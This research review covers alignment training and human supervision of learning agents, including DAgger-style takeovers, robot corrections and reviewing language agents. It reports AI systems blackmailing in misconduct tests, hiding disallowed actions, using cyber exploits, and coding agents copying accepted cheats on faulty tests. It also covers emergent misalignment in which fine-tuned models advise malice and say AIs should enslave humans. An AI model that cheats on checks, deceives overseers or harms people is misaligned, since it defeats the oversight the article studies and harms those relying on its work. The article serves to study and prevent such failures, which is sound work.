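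Low scores on these tests can also be misleading. Training directly on similar scenarios didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had used this approach for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations less like them. Training on a test's scenarios therefore makes the test less reliable for detecting misconduct, without fixing much of the problem.

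In the data set that led to the best audit results, a person describes a dilemma and the model gives advice, with no agents involved. This suggests that training on situations unlike the test can be an advantage, but the advice examples also had better answers. Claude had revised each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, misconduct in the original tests was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The examples of declining weren't revised this way, so it isn't clear how much of the wider improvement came from the change of situation and how much from the quality of the answers.

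In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These texts didn't demonstrate the tested behaviour, and many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. Even adding tool descriptions to chat-based training helped a little, although the model never needed the tools.

Misconduct continued despite better scores on these tests. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to hide disallowed actions.

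Training against tests can have wider benefits than Kutasov and colleagues found. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents search for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents chose methods by their scores on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. One possible reason is that each method had to do well on several benchmarks at once, which makes a narrow fix harder to find, whereas Kutasov and colleagues' direct training used one family of scenarios.

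### Cheating learned from teammates

What other agents write can also put a model in an unfamiliar situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated, and 7% of agents working alone did so.

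Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that gap could come from problems that tempt every agent to cheat. A further experiment controlled for this by giving agents the same problems with and without a cheat planted in the record. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Luna's rate was high even without a planted cheat because the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another comparison, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with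 4 of 68 team agents who did not see it.

Agents seem to copy cheats both because the label acts as permission and because the code shows them how to pass. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In a separate test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents also repeated a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, which resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with wrong sums.

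In a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings worked less well if the record labelled the cheat as accepted. In small teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat had that label, compared with 20% when it had no label.

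Most of these experiments began with a planted cheat, which had little effect on fresh agents. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent worked from the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

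Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports a case at Google DeepMind in which agents cheated in a way nobody had planted. 100 Gemini agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures under instructions not to cheat. One found a flaw in the grading program, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating. According to Vaid, the agents that reported it had no way to stop it.

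A single entry in a shared file can change the agent's behaviour at once, whereas a van drifts off the road through a series of small errors. Recovery data might still help. It would consist of examples in which the record contains an accepted cheat and the agent reports the faulty test. Vaid used released models and didn't try retraining them.

### When later training undoes earlier training

Safe behaviour can also disappear during later fine-tuning, even if the new data are harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on three ordinary tasks. Before the fine-tuning, the model gave harmful replies to 1.5% of their test requests.

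| New task | Harmful replies after standard fine-tuning | Harmful replies with protected openings | Task score, standard | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School arithmetic | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Their protection limits how far the first few tokens of a reply can move away from the original model. It multiplies the update for each token by

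2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β),

where p_old is the probability that the original model gave to the token and p_new is the current one. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the new probability grows. Once fine-tuning has made a token four times as likely, the factor is 0.12 for β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, but still 0.93 for β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth. The method supports their view that much of the safety training sits at the start of the reply. Gemma hardly needed it, since its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.8% to no more than 2.9% with standard fine-tuning on these tasks.

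On-policy training may cause less damage in the first place. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it strengthens answers the model already gives, while supervised fine-tuning can move the model arbitrarily far to match the demonstrations.

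Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own style 30% of the time, correctly in a textbook's style 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Training that rewards correct answers can remove the wrong ones and leave the two styles in their old proportions. The divergence KL(new ‖ old) is then log(1/0.31) = 1.17. Fine-tuning on textbook answers until the model writes nothing else gives log(1/0.01) = 4.61. Both models are always right, but the second no longer writes in its own style, a change that can disturb other behaviour.

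The result held for language models and for a robot policy, so it is one of the few lessons here with direct evidence from both fields. But the experiments measured general abilities, and refusals might behave differently. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning they used was itself safety training. The finding therefore doesn't show whether the benefits would survive long training on, for example, programming alone. Reinforcement learning can also teach new misconduct if the misconduct is rewarded.

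### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting models gave malicious advice and claimed that AIs should enslave humans. This broad effect didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

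The comparison with the security class suggests that the model generalised from the apparent intention behind the code. Covariate shift doesn't explain the bad answers, because they can come in reply to an ordinary question, before the model has made any mistake that could lead to another, and on subjects where the original model behaved well. Plain imitation doesn't explain them either, because the examples contained no opinions about humans and AIs. Asking the same expert for more labels, as DAgger would, could only add to the problem.

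Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes a 2025 study in which models that learned to cheat on their tasks became misaligned more generally. Adding a single line to the training prompt saying that the cheating was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment. The researchers hypothesize that pretraining associates cheating with other bad conduct, and that the added line breaks the association. The post objects that a fix that depends on the wording of a prompt isn't a fix. The result is still informative about the cause, because the line changes what the cheating implies about the model without changing the cheating itself.

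The same tendency may explain some of the good results. If training on a few thousand examples of careless code can make a model worse in general, training on thoughtful advice about other people's dilemmas might make it better in general, as it seemed to in Kutasov and colleagues' audits. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether the two effects share a mechanism.

ALVINN couldn't have generalised this way. If its driver had taken every left-hand bend too fast, the network might have learned to drive badly on right-hand bends too, but it had no concept of a reckless person that could lead to other bad habits. Robot policies built on pretrained language models might have one. A researcher could test this in simulation by training one robot to put cups down so carelessly that they tip over, and a second robot on the same movements but with an instruction to tip the cups over. The researcher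 would then watch how each robot hands someone a knife. If only the first was careless with the knife, the effect would have carried over to physical actions.

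## Human supervision while the learner acts

A learner can get corrections on its own mistakes only if someone lets it make them. Mistakes did no harm in the racing game Ross and colleagues used, but a real car that leaves the road may hit someone. The risk is highest early in training, when the policy has seen the least data.

Researchers can simulate some mistakes instead of letting the robot make them. *Diffusion Meets DAgger* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) updated Pomerleau's shifted images by using an image generator to draw what a camera on a robot's hand would have seen a few centimetres off course. With eight demonstrations of pushing an apple to a target, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 20% for plain cloning. But the method covers only small displacements for which software can calculate the way back. For larger mistakes, the learner has to act under the supervision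 of someone who can stop it.

### Who decides when to take over

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, left the decision to a second network. Their method, SafeDAgger, trains this network to predict when the learner will disagree with the expert. It flags a state as unsafe if it expects

(learner's steering − expert's steering)² > 0.0025.

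The learner's steering may differ from the expert's by up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The expert drives in flagged states, and only those states enter the training data. Both networks then retrain, which keeps the safety network up to date with the learner's weaknesses.

In a racing simulator, even a cloned policy drove perfectly with the safety network on, and the expert had control only 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly by itself, and it improved much faster than a DAgger learner with the same number of training examples.

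The expert here was a program, which can take control at any moment without trouble. People label worse when their steering has no effect, and *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adds that switching control back and forth also causes problems. The car seems to lag, the person may overcorrect, and the learner then trains on any overcorrections.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the learner, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, steers back to safety, then returns control. Only the person's actions during these takeovers enter the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy never hit one or left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. These counts are too small to prove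 much. In simulation, DAgger became less stable in later rounds, when the person had control less often. That fits the explanation about poor labels, though nobody measured label quality directly.

HG-DAgger needs someone to watch all the time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, wanted one person to be able to supervise several robots, so their robot asks for help within a budget. They define the burden on the person, in time steps, as

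burden = number of takeovers × (cost of switching + length of a takeover).

In Hoque and colleagues' method, the robot asks for help if its state is novel or risky. They measure novelty by training several policies on different samples of the data and checking how much the policies' actions vary. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state. They added risk because a robot can fail in a familiar state, for instance while fitting a ring over a peg. SafeDAgger's criterion, disagreement with the expert, is a poor measure of this risk because a small disagreement near the peg can ruin the task, while a large one may be harmless when the gripper is moving through empty space.

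The user sets the budget, for example 1% of time steps. The software then picks thresholds for novelty and risk that 1% of the robot's past states would have exceeded.

| Method | The expert takes over when | The learner gets control back when |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | A network predicts a large disagreement | The predicted disagreement is small |
| HG-DAgger | The person judges the state unsafe | The person returns control |
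| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk exceeds its threshold | Robot and person choose similar actions, and risk is below its usual level |

Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on the ring task in simulation.

| Method | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57% |
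| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73% |

Removing either novelty or risk from ThriftyDAgger lowered its success to 49%. But the person supplied more than twice as many actions with ThriftyDAgger as with HG-DAgger, so some of the advantage may come from having more data. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger is easier on the person only if each switch counts as more than about 38 time steps. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is the main burden of HG-DAgger.

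In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, they also played a memory card game between requests for help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, which interrupted people 8 times, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them 22 times. With HG-DAgger, the robots completed 5.1, even though people had no card game to distract them.

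### Taking over too early or too late

The timing of a takeover also determines what the learner can learn from it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, tested this on a simulated drawer task in which the robot had to grasp an object in an unfamiliar pose. They trained copies of one policy on the same number of expert actions, recorded after takeovers at different moments. Success was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert waited until step 80. After an early takeover, much of the recording covers things the robot can already do. If the expert takes over late, the recording begins after the mistake, so it may show how to correct the mistake but not how to avoid it.

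One method adjusts the robot's threshold for requesting help after every expert takeover. If the expert's first move reverses what the robot just did, the request came too late, and the threshold falls. If the robot would have made the expert's moves anyway, the request came too early, and the threshold rises. The resulting policies had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 simulated settings. However, the simulations used programs as experts and a fixed rule that reacted to failures in place of human judgement, so they don't show that the method times takeovers better than an attentive person would.

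### Corrections combined with practice

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence went beyond imitation. π∗0.6 is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They train it for a particular task as follows.

1. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts they take over to correct mistakes.
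3. Train a second network on all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. Mark an action as good if it improved this prediction by enough, or if a person made it as a correction. Mark the rest as bad.
5. Train the policy on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works, this input always says "good".

The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them. When the robot made espresso or folded varied laundry, the method more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures, compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

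It isn't clear how much the human corrections contributed, because nobody compared equal amounts of practice with and without them on the same task. For assembling boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot practised without corrections, for 300 attempts per round, and still became 50% more productive.

Amin and colleagues think corrections are useful mainly for large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the robot, even expert operators vary in quality, and a correction can't teach subtle things such as overall speed. In DAgger's theory, by contrast, the expert's labels are the standard for judging the learner. In Amin and colleagues' work, people still had to score the attempts and reset the scene after each one.

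### A learner that asks when it is unsure

Some tasks can't be restarted after a mistake. A sales representative who offends a client, for example, can't begin the relationship again. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a learner for such tasks.

1. Start with a list of possible demonstrators, each with a prior weight.
2. Whenever the real demonstrator acts, update the weights by Bayes' rule.
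3. Keep every candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all likelier candidates.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it.
5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose two candidates remain. One goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the other goes left or right equally often. The learner goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30%, and asks 20%. If any remaining candidate would never take an action, the learner never takes it without asking.

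The main result is that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the learner acts. This is because the learner never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the real demonstrator is among the remaining candidates. With probability θ, the learner asks the demonstrator to choose instead, so the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. If θ stays below 5% for 100 steps, no event becomes more than about 131 times (1.05^100) as likely. A one-in-a-million accident would then have a chance of at most about one in 7,600.

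Most of the proof goes into showing that the learner asks less and less. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the real demonstrator's prior weight. Since this is finite, θ has to shrink towards zero, though the learner may never stop asking altogether.

The guarantee needs several things to be true.

- The real demonstrator is on the list of candidates. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator.
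- α is well below w, which nobody knows in advance. The real demonstrator always stays among the remaining candidates with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A client who gets angry on learning that a program wrote an email breaks this assumption.
- The demonstrator is always available when the learner asks, and is safe to imitate.

Even then, the formal bound on bad events is extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, it gives no guarantee over 100 steps unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^−920. The theorem therefore shows that such a learner can exist, but it can't be used to certify a real one. The learner did much better than the bound in a small simulation, where it picked restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It began with about half a million candidates and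 asked the demonstrator for help about 490 times in about 12,300 recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

ThriftyDAgger's novelty measure is a similar but more practical rule, which also triggers a request for help when several models disagree. But it compares a few networks trained on similar data, and these can all agree on the wrong action.

### Whether imitating a person is safe

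Staying close to the demonstrator is reassuring only if an approximate imitation of a person is safe. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) doubted that it is. People plan, so a flexible model that imitates their decisions will probably learn some form of planning, because planning explains the data more simply than a long list of responses does. But it probably won't learn exactly the same form. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without any limit. Such a model might seek power or resources as a means to its goals, even though the person never did. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters.

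One commenter replied that a second network, trained to tell the imitation from the person, should detect behaviour as out of character as seizing an AI laboratory. Krueger didn't expect imitation that good to be available in time. Another commenter noted that some proposals involve imitating only small pieces of human behaviour, which a model might learn exactly.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute Krueger's argument and five others. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few people would accept human extinction. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, so they think it is unlikely to take control and let everyone die.

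This argument is strong for an imitator that is accurate everywhere, but Krueger is concerned about one that is accurate in ordinary situations and wrong in situations nobody recorded. A low error on recordings doesn't rule that out. If a limited planner and an unlimited one would have made all the same recorded choices, the recordings can't show which one the model has learned. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's rule would help, because a learner that still considered both possible would be likely to ask once their choices differed. Cohen and Hutter discuss only extinction, but an accurate imitation of a person could still do the kinds of harm that people do. Today's chatbots can't settle the dispute, because they were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

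### Supervising language agents

Language agents have a large advantage over cars because they can usually wait. A coding agent can pause before running a command until someone answers, so the reviewer doesn't need fast reactions and lag doesn't spoil the labels. For agents that work outside a sandbox, with real accounts and people, it would make sense to consider whether anyone can undo an action, in addition to ThriftyDAgger's conditions of novelty and risk. An agent could draft an email freely but need approval to send it.

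Judging the agent's work is harder. A driver can see at a glance that a car is heading off the road. Kelly and colleagues warn against using HG-DAgger where the expert can't quickly recognise danger and react. An agent on a long task might write 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, which would take five hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer who reads only the last few turns may miss a wrong assumption in the third turn. Reading everything may not help either if the task is beyond the reviewer's ability, and for some tasks the expert that DAgger relies on may not exist.

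Reading time also affects how often an agent should ask for help, because the burden formula counts it as part of the burden of each switch. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to catch up and 2 minutes to make a correction, six requests take 132 minutes. Two requests with 10-minute corrections take only 60. A few long takeovers are therefore likely to take less of the reviewer's time than many short ones. But a budget controls only how much people work. Thresholds set on harmless tasks identify the states that were unusual in those tasks, which doesn't establish which states are dangerous elsewhere.

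A teacher model can read the whole history at any hour, which removes most of the burden of human supervision. But it also passes on its faults, and those the student shares are the hardest to find. Two models with similar training may both classify deleting a folder as safe, and a rule that triggers human review only when they disagree would then miss the error. People's limited time is probably best spent reviewing irreversible actions and a random sample of cases where the models agreed.

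### What to record

Besides training a policy, records of takeovers can be used to set a warning threshold. Kelly and colleagues logged how much the networks in their learner disagreed each time a person took over, and set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the trained policy's collision rate was 12 times lower when it started with disagreement below the threshold than above it.

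For a language agent, a team should record at least the following for each takeover.

- The complete state, including the agent's history and any files or accounts it could change.
- Whether a person, the agent or an automatic rule started the takeover, and how uncertain the agent was.
- What the agent was about to do, and what the person did instead.
- The first wrong step, identified afterwards, and the number of steps between it and the takeover.
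- Whether the person had to undo earlier work, and what nobody could undo.
- When the agent got control back, and how the task ended.

The delay between an error and its correction determines what the correction teaches. Suppose an agent misreads a specification at turn 12 and a reviewer takes over at turn 30, after a test fails. Training on the reviewer's turns teaches the agent to repair the consequences of the misreading. To teach it to read the specification correctly, someone also has to label turn 12. This is easy with text if the team kept the history.

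The log should also include some states in which nobody intervened, because the agent may have been right or the reviewer may not have been paying attention. Suppose people intervened in 50 of 10,000 states, and a careful check of 200 of the others finds 2 in which they should have. That suggests they missed about 100 mistakes, twice as many as they caught. With only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 350, so the team would need to check a larger sample before trusting its reviewers.
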